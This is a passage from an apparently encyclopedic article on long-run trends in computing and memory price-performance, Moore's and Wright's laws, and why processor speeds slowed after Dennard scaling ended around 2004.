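Nordhaus's method of calculating costs probably explains most of the difference between his figures and those of other sources. They divide a machine's purchase price by its speed, while Nordhaus used the cost of each second of use. His 2002 version sets annual interest and depreciation at 30 percent of the purchase price and spreads them over 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds. One second therefore costs about one 24-millionth of the purchase price, a little over seven orders of magnitude less. The 2007 figures for manual work support this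 reading. They put the cost of a million units of computing power at 278 hours of labour, the time a million calculations take at one per second.

Reading the series as purchase prices therefore leads to large errors, for example when estimating the cost of buying a machine as powerful as a human brain. The growth rates are unaffected, because multiplying every price by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

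The slope would change only if the right factor varied over time. For example, modern data-centre computers may run all year, or 8,760 hours rather than 2,000. Correcting for this would add about two doublings to the 40 since 1945.

### Other estimates of computing per dollar

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted curves to a different collection of machines as part of a study of brain simulation. According to AI Impacts, they found that instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. FLOP/s per dollar rose tenfold every 7.7 years, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 1.7 and 2.3 years (the tenfold times multiplied by log₁₀ 2).

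Over 36 years, doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years produce growth that differs by a factor of nearly 60, so it matters which operations a forecaster counts. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a machine's FLOP/s rises as its instructions per second to the power 0.89. This would lengthen the time for a tenfold increase only from 5.6 to 6.3 years. The rest of the gap may come from the samples, since fewer machines have published FLOP/s figures.

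The estimates for instructions agree closely with Nordhaus's, but they are not fully independent. Sandberg and Bostrom used a list compiled by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used in his 2007 article for machines up to 2003. Another series, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, draws largely on Moravec, as did Nordhaus's first version. Their series shows a gain of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years, or a doubling every 1.6 years. For the decades before the 1940s, it shows a tenfold gain in about 20 years, or a doubling every six years, which is close to Gray's figure.

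The studies' estimates differ more for the years after 2000. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, instructions per dollar doubled every 1.2 years from 2000 to 2014. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found a sharp slowdown. They matched processors' scores on four benchmarks with release prices. Two benchmarks measure how fast a machine finishes a single task, and the other two measure how many tasks it completes in a given time.

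Coyle and Hampton report changes in the base-10 logarithm of computing cost, printed as percentages. Their average fall of 19.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2005 is a change of 0.195 in the logarithm, so computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.57 a year and doubled every 1.5 years. The same conversion gives doubling times of 3.4 years for 2005 to 2015 and 21 years for 2015 to 2022. Reading the 19.5 percent as ordinary yearly growth would give a doubling time of almost four years for 2000 to 2005.

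The last figure averages gains on some benchmarks with losses on others. On the two benchmarks that run many tasks at once, the doubling time after 2015 was about six to seven years. On single tasks with heavy floating-point arithmetic, computing became more expensive. The average therefore understates progress on work that can be divided among a processor's cores. GPUs improved faster, with a doubling time of 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022.

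Coyle and Hampton have the stronger evidence for these years, because they use real programs and match each processor with its price. AI Impacts also notes that growth in Muehlhauser and Rieber's series seems to slow sharply at the end. AI Impacts' own figures for the cheapest hardware from about 2011 to 2017 imply a doubling time of three to nearly five years.

### Computing compared with storage and communication

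Kurzweil's claim covers information technology in general, not just calculation. In *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated how much information humanity could handle from 1986 to 2007. They tracked 60 technologies, from books and vinyl records to mobile phones and supercomputers. They estimated the total computing and storage capacities of the devices in use, but for communication they estimated the information that people actually sent or received.

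General-purpose computing grew by 58 percent a year, doubling every 1.5 years. Two-way telecommunication grew by 28 percent a year, doubling every 2.8 years, and storage grew by 23 percent, doubling every 3.3 years. Broadcasting grew by 6 percent a year, roughly the pace of the world economy, and took about 12 years to double. Over the 21 years, computing capacity rose about 15,000-fold and storage capacity about 77-fold.

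*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) revised three of these rates slightly, to 61 percent for computing, 25 percent for storage and 7 percent for broadcasting. It also counted chips that do one kind of job inside another device, such as graphics processors and the controllers in cars and microwave ovens. The capacity of these chips grew by 86 percent a year, doubling every 13 months. The share of all computing done by general-purpose computers fell from 41 percent in 1986 to 3 percent in 2007.

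These figures measure quantity, so they do not show how quickly each technology improved. Broadcasting grew slowly partly because people can watch only so much television. The storage figure includes analog media such as videotape, paper and film, which held most of the world's stored information until the early 2000s, so digital storage grew much faster than the total.

The quantities provide a useful check on Nordhaus's rates, which imply that the computing a dollar buys rose about 640,000-fold from 1986 to 2006. At Hilbert and López's original rate, general-purpose capacity grew only about 9,400-fold over those years. If both figures described the same machines, world spending on general-purpose computers would have had to fall by more than 98 percent, which clearly did not happen.

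Some of the difference must come from the measures, since Hilbert and López count instructions while Nordhaus uses benchmark scores. The choice of machines may also matter. Nordhaus notes that the price of the computers in his sample fell sharply after personal computers appeared. This switch from expensive to cheap machines made computing per dollar rise faster in the sample than it did for buyers who had used cheap machines all along, so yearly doubling is probably too fast an estimate for the typical computer of those decades.

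### Memory and disk prices

In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Muehlhauser and Rieber questioned Kurzweil's statement that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. They found that instructions per dollar were still on trend but several kinds of memory were not.

DRAM is a computer's main working memory. The amount a dollar buys grew almost exactly exponentially for many years, then more slowly. Growth in the capacity of each chip slowed in a similar way, according to a textbook by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote. For 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled chip capacity every three years, so it doubled every 18 months. The doubling time lengthened to two years starting in 1998, and to four years between 2006 and 2010. SRAM, a faster and more expensive kind of memory, became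 cheaper very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

The cost of a gigabyte of disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years. This trend broke in October 2011 because floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. Companies that had planned on ever cheaper storage had trouble providing their services at the prices they had expected to charge.

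StorageNewsletter's *History of HDDs and Flash* points to a Computerworld anniversary article in which the price of storage falls from $1 million to 2 cents per gigabyte. That is a 50 million-fold improvement, or between 25 and 26 doublings. If the article covers the magazine's first 50 years, as the series name suggests, storage per dollar doubled about every two years, before adjusting for inflation.

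In *Trends in Computing* (2011), Blok tracked the prices of computer parts in Canadian shops every month until January 2021. By then, memory per dollar was doubling every 53 months (±19 months), while disk capacity per dollar was falling at a rate that would halve it in about seven years. Blok's method gives most weight to the preceding year and a half, so these figures describe the pace at that time and can change quickly. Still, Blok, who began the project to find out whether computer performance really doubled every year or two, remarked in 2025 on how different the trends had become.

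Whether memory became cheaper in the early 2020s depended on its type. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the cost per gigabyte of DDR4, a standard type of DRAM, fell to 54 percent of its 2022 level by 2025. At that pace, memory per dollar doubles every 3.4 years. The cost of moving data to and from DDR4 fell slightly faster over the same period. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips to supply AI processors, became about 35 percent more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make.

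The HBM figure is less certain than the DDR4 figure. According to Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a collection of historical and current prices, manufacturers sell HBM under confidential contracts, and the available figures are sparse estimates by industry analysts.

All memory prices then surged in 2026, although Ma and Patterson expect ordinary DRAM to resume its decline. They are less optimistic about density. DRAM chips reached 8 gigabits in 2014, and quadrupling that capacity will take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold increases took three to six. Flash memory, which keeps data without power, still doubles its capacity every three years.

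### Doubling times compared

The table shows how long each quantity took to double. The per-dollar figures for computing are adjusted for inflation, but Blok's are not.

| Metric | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1850–1945 | no clear trend | Nordhaus |
| Computing per dollar | 1940–2001 | 1.6 years | Nordhaus, working paper |
| Computing per dollar | 1945–2006 | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
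| Instructions per second per dollar | 1940s–2000s | 1.7 years | Sandberg and Bostrom, in AI Impacts |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1940s–2000s | 2.3 years | Sandberg and Bostrom, in AI Impacts |
| Processor performance per dollar | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Processor performance per dollar | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| Processor performance per dollar | 2015–2022 | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
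| GPU FLOP/s per dollar | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| World general-purpose computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 1.5 years | Hilbert and López |
| World two-way telecommunication | 1986–2007 | 2.8 years | Hilbert and López |
| World storage capacity | 1986–2007 | 3.3 years | Hilbert and López |
| World broadcasting | 1986–2007 | 12 years | Hilbert and López |
| DRAM capacity per chip | 2006–2010 | 4 years | Muehlhauser and Rieber |
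| Disk capacity per dollar | pace in January 2021 | shrinking | Blok |
| DDR4 memory per dollar | 2022–2025 | 3.4 years | Ma and Patterson |
| HBM memory per dollar | 2023–2025 | shrinking | Ma and Patterson |

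## Is the long-run trend a steady exponential?

Measured doubling times for computing vary widely between periods. Some variation would appear even if growth were a steady exponential, because a few outstanding machines can shift the figure for a whole decade. Statisticians therefore fit both a steady exponential and a curve whose doubling time can change to the entire series, and check whether the second fits better by more than chance would explain. Nagy and colleagues did this in 2011 for six long series and rejected the steady exponential in all of them in favour of accelerating growth. However, processors have improved more slowly since about 2005.

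### Why a straight-looking line is weak evidence

Even a very large total amount of growth is weak evidence about the path it took. Muehlhauser and Rieber recount how Kurzweil answered Tuomi's criticisms by comparing a quarter-MIPS computer he used in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a recently bought 1,000-MIPS computer that cost 2,000 dollars. If Tuomi were right, Kurzweil wrote, these computers "never really existed". But Tuomi had claimed only that progress was not strictly exponential, not that it was linear. The two machines differ by a factor of millions in speed per dollar, but two data points can't show whether the growth between them was exponential.

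A chart with many points is better evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose that growth speeds up evenly over a century, from one doubling every three years to one every year. A straight line fitted to the logarithms still accounts for 98 percent of their variation. The line lies below the data by a factor of nearly 50 at each end and above them by a factor of seven in the middle, but these gaps are easy to miss on a chart that covers 20 orders of magnitude. The line is a poor forecast because its slope implies about 100-fold growth over the next decade, while the series would grow about 1,300-fold if it kept speeding up at the same rate.

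Muehlhauser and Rieber relied on such a chart when they judged that instructions per dollar were still on trend in 2014. Much of their data came from a collection that Koh and Magee, two researchers on technological change, published in 2006. Nagy and colleagues used the same collection and found acceleration.

Deviations from the trend in neighbouring years also tend to be similar. If one exceptional machine puts the record above the trend, the record will probably still be above it a year later. Ten such points contain less information than ten independent ones, so testing them as if they were independent can make random drift look like a change in the trend.

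### A test on six series

Three of Koh and Magee's six series measure information storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, and calculations per second. The other three measure storage, bandwidth and calculation speed per dollar. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century. The technologies range from punch cards to optical disks, from single cables to optical fibre, and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

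Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms. When Nagy and colleagues examined the deviations from these lines, they found that the trends were curved and that the deviations were not independent. They replaced the straight line with a more flexible formula:

ln y(t) = (1/λ)·ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

Here y is performance, t is the year, α and β set the level and pace of growth, and ε is the deviation from the trend. The shape parameter λ determines the type of growth. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes ln y = α + βt + ε, which is a steady exponential. The doubling time shrinks over time if λ is below zero and lengthens if λ is above zero. Without ε, the formula solves Ord's growth equation, dA/dt = k·Aʳ, with r = 1 − λ.

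In this model the doubling time changes by λ·ln 2 years per year. Even a small departure of λ from zero matters, because a λ of about −0.03 shortens the doubling time from three years to one over a century. The model also allows deviations from the trend to be correlated, with the correlation fading exponentially as the gap between two dates grows.

Nagy and colleagues estimated a λ below zero for all six series, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals included zero. They therefore rejected constant doubling times for storage and communication as well as for calculation.

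They also offer a possible explanation for the formula. Suppose an innovation has many requirements and becomes possible only when engineers have met them all. If the dates on which they meet each requirement are sufficiently independent, probability theory gives a standard set of distributions for the latest date. Together with some assumptions about costs, these distributions lead to the formula above. But the derivation permits positive, zero and negative values of λ, so it does not explain why growth accelerated.

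### Curves that the data cannot rank

When λ is negative, this formula (a power function) reaches infinity at a finite date, as Ord's equation does when r is above 1. The fit to each series gives such a date, but the errors are too large for the dates to mean much. Nagy and colleagues also fitted two other accelerating curves.

One alternative to a steady exponential is a pair of exponentials, with one constant growth rate before a break year, τ, and another afterwards. The break year is estimated from the data. The other alternative is Kurzweil's double exponential, ln y = ζ + exp(η + θt), where ζ, η and θ are constants.

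More flexible curves nearly always fit better, so the researchers compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower score is better. The likelihood measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. An extra parameter improves the score only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than the square root of the number of data points, which is six for 36 points. The steady exponential has four parameters, two of which describe the deviations. The power function and the double exponential have five, and the two-piece exponential has six.

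The two-piece exponential scored better than the power function in every series except bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the power function in four of the six series. But the differences were too small for a firm ranking, and Nagy and colleagues did not rule out that the double exponential might predict best. One weakness of forecasting with the two-piece curve is that a trend that changed once can change again.

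The following example shows why such curves can fit the past about equally well and still disagree about the future. Suppose that the doubling time fell from three years in 1900 to one year in 2000, roughly as on Kurzweil's schedule. The table projects growth from 2000 onward:

| Type of growth | By 2010 | By 2020 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every year | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold | 1 billion-fold |
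| Double exponential | 1,500-fold | 5 million-fold | 50 billion-fold |
| Power function | 2,300-fold | 49 million-fold | 60 trillion-fold |

After 10 years the highest and lowest projections differ by little more than a factor of two, which ordinary scatter in the data could hide. After 30 years they differ by a factor of nearly 60,000, and in 2050 the power function becomes infinite.

There is some theoretical reason to doubt the power function in particular. Ord shows that once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes, growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Designing a chip and building a factory for it still take years. Ord also warns that near the border between the two kinds of superexponential growth, we can barely tell from measurements which kind is under way.

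Magee, who helped to compile the data, has continued to describe progress as exponential. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, give improvement rates from 3.1 to 65 percent a year for different technologies and call them "roughly time independent". Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, suggest that progress is exponential because inventors combine existing ideas, so the stock of ideas grows in proportion to its own size. In their account, how much a technology gains from new ideas depends on how strongly its parts interact and on how its performance changes with the dimensions of the design.

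This view can be reconciled with the 2011 results. Magee defines a technology by the knowledge it uses as well as by its purpose, so mechanical calculators and integrated circuits count as different technologies. Each could improve at a constant rate while improvement in calculation as a whole accelerated, because faster-improving technologies replaced slower ones. The acceleration would then depend on new technologies arriving in time, which the curve does not guarantee.

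### How the choice of data bends the curve

Much of the measured acceleration may come from the starting date. Nordhaus's series is nearly flat before the Second World War and steep afterwards, so a smooth curve fitted to the whole series has to bend upward even if growth after the war was steady. Evidence that the doubling time has changed since the nineteenth century therefore does not show that it kept shrinking after 1945.

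Using only record-holders can also distort the trend. A record never falls, so a slump leaves a gap in the data where an average would show a decline. The best of a thousand machines will also usually beat the best of ten, even if the typical machine is no better. If historical sources cover more machines in later decades, the record rises faster than the technology improves.

Charts of famous machines have a similar problem. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a paper on the idea of a technological singularity, warns about data selection in Kurzweil's plots, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had done earlier. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* describes every point on its version of the chart as the frontier of its day, including a machine from the 1890 census and one that broke the German Enigma cipher. The early decades have few points, so replacing two or three could noticeably change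 the bend.

Analysts have even more freedom of choice when they split a trend into segments. Steve Jurvetson, the investor who wrote that post, cautioned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Their fitting procedure chose the break year automatically, which removes personal judgement. But when a procedure tries many years, the best-fitting one can appear to mark a break even if the trend never changed. The standard test for comparing one exponential with two does not account for this search, so it can overstate the evidence for a break. The test of λ avoids this problem because it involves no break year.

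Recent work on AI has developed better methods for estimating when a growth rate changed. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, tries every date that leaves at least three models on each side. It resamples the data 1,000 times and chooses the date again each time. One of its measures doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every three months afterwards. The 95 percent interval for the later doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Holding the date fixed narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

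Other tests for acceleration in AI have been less conclusive. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares doubling times before and after each of several years. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and there were too few data to detect smaller ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that measured AI capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just under the study's threshold of two for an acceleration. All three studies concern what AI systems can do or how efficiently they learn, so they don't show whether hardware progress has accelerated.

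Researchers can avoid searching the data for a break year by choosing the year on other grounds. In *Discovering a Regularity*, a study of 800 years of small arms, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) set the break in one of their models at 1832, a year already chosen on historical grounds. However, they combined range, rate of fire and other properties into a measure designed to follow a regular trend, so its regularity is partly built in.

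Even within the microchip era, the measured rate depends on which years a researcher picks. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found that the density of Intel's chips rose in six waves from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density increased at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. A tenfold rise is a doubling every 1.8 years over six years, or every 2.7 years over the full nine. A trend fitted to a single decade could therefore appear to speed up or slow down depending on where in a wave the decade began.

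### Progress with time or with production?

All these curves treat progress as a function of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes, proposed that it depends on production instead. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = B·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w measures how quickly costs fall with experience. In the general sense that economists use, Moore's law makes cost depend on time alone, so cost = C·e^(−mt), where C is a constant and m is the yearly rate of decline. The usual reason given for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things. If this is right, a society can speed up progress by producing more, whereas under Moore's law more production makes no difference.

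In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each past year, they fitted the formulas only to earlier data and checked the forecasts against what happened next (hindcasting). Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws.

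Nordhaus proposed a formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past data well, but in hindcasting its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. The 2011 study judged the double exponential and its rivals by their fit to past data, so they may also predict badly.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Sahal showed in 1979 that Moore's law and exponential growth in cumulative production together imply Wright's law. If cumulative production is x = A·e^(gt), where A is a constant and g is the growth rate, then t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law gives a cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g.

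Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give separate estimates of all three numbers for 51 technologies, so their data provide a check. The rates below are instantaneous:

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost (m) | Yearly growth of cumulative production (g) | m/g | w, estimated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
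| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Hard disks | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

For transistors, a w of 0.85 means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 44 percent. Production doubled every 1.2 years, so the cost halved every 1.4 years. The same data therefore support either a law that relates cost to cumulative production or one that relates cost to time.

To tell the laws apart, researchers need technologies whose production grew unevenly. Even then, adding up all past output smooths out the fluctuations. For hard disks, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was 0.31 for production but only 0.13 for cumulative production.

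Correlation between cost and production also does not establish that one causes the other. Lower prices raise sales, so causation may run partly from cost to production. Two quantities that both follow trends will correlate even if they are unrelated. Lafond and colleagues found a warning sign of this in about half of their technologies when they compared levels of cost and production, so they related yearly changes instead. Their data come largely from published experience curves, so technologies that never followed such a curve may be missing.

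If Wright's law is right, the long-run acceleration could reflect faster growth in the production of computing equipment, and progress would slow when production growth slowed. Nagy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that Moore's law may give much worse long-term forecasts than Wright's law, because information technology had improved faster than exponentially.

The boom in AI chips, whose sales double every nine months, might help distinguish between the laws. If cumulative production grew at that pace and the transistor's w of 0.85 applied, performance per dollar would double about every eleven months. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles every 1.7 years. This is only weak evidence against Wright's law, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin and AI chips use manufacturing methods that the industry also develops on other chips, whose output grows more slowly.

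### The years since 2005

Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, so later years can be used to test the accelerating curves. If the curves were right, doubling times should have kept shrinking, but for ordinary processors they lengthened.

Coyle and Hampton allowed the trend to change in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling, which had let smaller transistors run faster without more power per unit of area, ended around 2004. They chose 2015 to keep the periods roughly equal. The cost of computing fell significantly more slowly after each date on three of their four benchmarks. On the fourth, which times single tasks with whole numbers, the estimated slowdown is not statistically significant.

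The doubling time of performance per dollar rose from 1.2 years in 2000–2005 to 2.8 years in 2005–2015 and 5.9 years in 2015–2022 (95 percent interval 4.8 to 7.6 years), even on the benchmark that runs many whole-number tasks at once, which favours chips with several cores. An accelerating trend would have given a doubling time of less than one year in the last period. Improvement in GPUs also slowed significantly after 2015. These figures describe a range of chips rather than record-holders, and most of the benchmarked processors were for servers, so the test does not exactly match the 2011 one.

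The data on supercomputers come closer to a series of record speeds. *Green HPC* identifies a clear break in the second half of 2013, after which supercomputer speeds grew more slowly, approaching a doubling every two years. This slowdown is more notable because larger budgets can also raise speeds.

Some earlier evidence for continued growth consisted of forecasts. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Kurzweil's 2005 chart of clock speed used an industry projection for 2001 to 2016, and that actual speeds fell far short of it.

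*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends the double exponential against these results. It applies Kurzweil's argument about paradigms to the GPU and argues that recent estimates capture only the flattening of one paradigm, and that the next could return computing to the old trend. It therefore projects that price-performance will improve about 1,000-fold from 2023 to 2030, compared with tenfold on an ordinary exponential. The author fitted the curve by eye and calls the numbers rough. But at the post's own doubling time of 0.93 years, price-performance would improve only about 190-fold in seven years, or slightly more as the doubling time shrinks.

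Computing could return to the old curve, but only if progress sped up sharply. If the growth rate had continued to triple every century from one doubling a year in 2000, price-performance would have doubled about 21 times between 2005 and 2023, but Kurzweil's own figures give 13.5. To catch up by 2030, it would have to double about 17 times in seven years, or once every five months. The paradigm argument also sets no limit on how long computing may lag behind the curve, so no slowdown could be evidence against it.

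Zhang proposes the opposite kind of curve, in which the chip industry keeps growing quickly but at a gradually declining rate, and cautiously bets that this pattern can last another 20 years. In the model of Nagy and colleagues, that would mean a λ above zero. Such a curve fits ordinary processors since 2005 much better than either accelerating curve does. It would not fit the whole period since the nineteenth century, because it leaves out the speed-up around the Second World War.

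## What made processors improve, and why did they slow after 2004?

Until about 2004, ordinary processors became faster largely because manufacturers kept shrinking the transistors. A smaller transistor switches faster and needs less power, so each generation of chips could hold more transistors and run them at a higher clock speed without getting much hotter. Keeping the heat down required lowering the voltage as the transistors shrank. When the voltage stopped falling fast enough, higher clock speeds produced too much heat, and manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up only work that can be divided into independent parts.

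### Dennard scaling

In the early 1970s, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and its supply voltage by the same factor, k, the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one. This is because the electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same.

Speed and power depend on the transistor's capacitance, C, which is the charge it must take on per volt in order to switch. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the control electrode divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. The current, I, also falls by k. The delay is the time this current takes to deliver the charge:

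delay ∝ C·V/I, which changes by (1/k)·(1/k)/(1/k) = 1/k

The transistor can therefore switch k times as often. Each switch uses energy proportional to C·V², so at clock frequency f:

power ∝ C·V²·f, which changes by (1/k)·(1/k²)·k = 1/k²

Power per transistor falls in proportion to its area, so a chip of the same size filled with smaller, faster transistors gives off the same heat as before.

González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, gives 30 percent as the reduction in dimensions with each generation of manufacturing, which makes k about 1.43:

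| Quantity | Change | One generation (k = 1.43) |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 1/k² | 0.49 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 2.04 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.70 |
| Clock speed | k | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.00 |

If each generation takes two years, as González assumes, total switching capacity doubles about every 16 months, as in the earlier correction of Kurzweil's argument. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) puts the interval at about 18 months, which would shorten the doubling time to a year and support Kurzweil's claim. But Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) measured a slower pace in *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors. They found that a generation took two to three years until the early 2000s, which gives a doubling time of 16 to 23 months.

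### From transistors to performance

Processors turned only part of this capacity into speed. Under Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, a processor's performance grows with the square root of its area, so doubling its transistors makes it only about 41 percent faster. González explains that the wiring between the parts of a processor grows faster than the number of parts, and that signals in wires did not speed up as much as transistors did. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that 50 to 80 percent of the logic gates in fast chips were repeaters, which only pass signals along. Memory was another obstacle because its response time improved by just 7 percent a year. Designers therefore used many transistors for caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data.

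Pollack's 41 percent and the 43 percent from faster switching together double performance in one generation. Better designs raised performance further. Pipelining splits the work on each instruction into short stages, as on an assembly line, so a processor can start one instruction before finishing the previous one. Shorter stages also allow a faster clock. Intel's 80386, released in 1985, had two stages, while a later version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Designers also built processors that run several instructions at once, reorder them to avoid waiting, and predict which branch a program will take.

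Danowitz and colleagues estimated how old processors would perform with newer transistors. By this method, manufacturing and design each contributed about half of the gains. If clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, processors would have run at about 500 megahertz in 2012 instead of several gigahertz.

The design techniques eventually brought diminishing returns. A deep pipeline holds dozens of unfinished instructions. If 15 of them are branches, the processor must guess each branch correctly 99.3 percent of the time to get all 15 right nine times out of ten. Every wrong guess wastes time and energy. González reports that some studies in the early 2000s put the best pipeline depth at about 50 stages. Later studies that accounted for power use found that far fewer stages were best, and designers settled on 10 to 20.

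### Why the voltage stopped falling

Chipmakers followed Dennard's rule only loosely, even in its best years. Danowitz and colleagues found that processors ran at 5 volts until the early 1990s because other components used that voltage and heat was not yet a problem. After that, the voltage fell roughly with the square root of the transistor's size. Keeping the voltage higher than under the rule made transistors faster and less sensitive to electrical noise, but made chips hotter. Power per unit of chip area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005, and according to González it passed that of a kitchen hot plate in the early 1990s.

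Leakage current kept engineers from solving the problem by lowering voltages. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control electrode exceeds a threshold. It switches quickly and reliably only if the supply voltage is well above this threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must lower the threshold too. But some current flows even below the threshold, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get through. This leakage rises roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt cut from the threshold. This rate depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor does not help. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) dates the leakage problem to the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004.

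If the voltage stays fixed while the dimensions shrink by a factor of k, the power formula shows that power per transistor is multiplied by (1/k)·1·k = 1, so it does not fall. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat from that area doubles in one generation. To prevent this, a manufacturer has to lower the clock speed by 30 percent, although the transistors could run 43 percent faster, or leave half of the chip idle. By González's figures, the voltage still fell by about 15 percent per generation, half of what Dennard's rule required. If the clock speed rose by the full 43 percent, heat per unit of area would then rise by 47 percent each generation.

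### The clock-speed plateau

Silicon has to stay below about 100 degrees Celsius, so cooling limits how much power a processor can use. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power as the main reason clock speeds stalled. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 for the same reason, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025).

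Clock speeds have risen slowly since then. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* gives 3 gigahertz for 2008 and 5 to 6 gigahertz for 2022, which is at most a doubling in 14 years. At the earlier pace of almost 40 percent a year, clock speeds would have risen about 110-fold over the same period.

Processors stagnated somewhat less than clock speeds suggest. Danowitz and colleagues found that transistors kept getting faster after 2000, but designers moved to shorter pipelines that do more work in each stage. These designs started at lower clock speeds and took years to catch up, which explains part of the plateau.

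### More cores and Amdahl's law

Using several cores saves power because a core's power use is proportional to its speed times the square of its voltage. A core that runs at 80 percent of the speed and 80 percent of the voltage uses 0.8³, or about half, of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one fast core and do 1.6 times as much work if both are kept busy.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl stated in 1967, gives the limit. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be divided among n cores, then

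speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 10 of those seconds are spent on steps that must run one after another. On 16 cores it takes 10 + 90/16 = 15.6 seconds, so it runs 6.4 times as fast. Doubling the number of cores to 32 cuts the time to 12.8 seconds, which makes the program only 22 percent faster. Adding more cores can never make it more than ten times as fast as on one core, because the sequential steps still take 10 seconds. Doubling the speed of all 16 cores would instead halve the running time.

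Real programs usually perform worse than the formula predicts, because cores have to exchange data and wait for each other. Heat also limits how many parts of a chip can run at full voltage at once, a problem engineers call dark silicon. Muehlhauser and Rieber warned in 2014 that dark silicon might slow the growth of computing per dollar.

*Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) argues that multicore chips could not keep up with the old doubling of performance every 18 to 24 months. But in the benchmark results that Coyle and Hampton collected, performance on many simultaneous tasks improved at about the old rate until around 2015, while improvement on single tasks slowed soon after 2005. Adding cores therefore made up for the lack of faster clocks for about ten years in servers that handle many separate requests, but it helped single programs much less.

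### How much processors slowed

The longest consistent record of single-processor speed comes from Hennessy and Patterson's textbook. Its first chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), gives growth rates on benchmarks that use whole numbers:

| Period | Performance growth per year | Doubling time | Clock-speed growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | under 15% |
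| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | under 2% |
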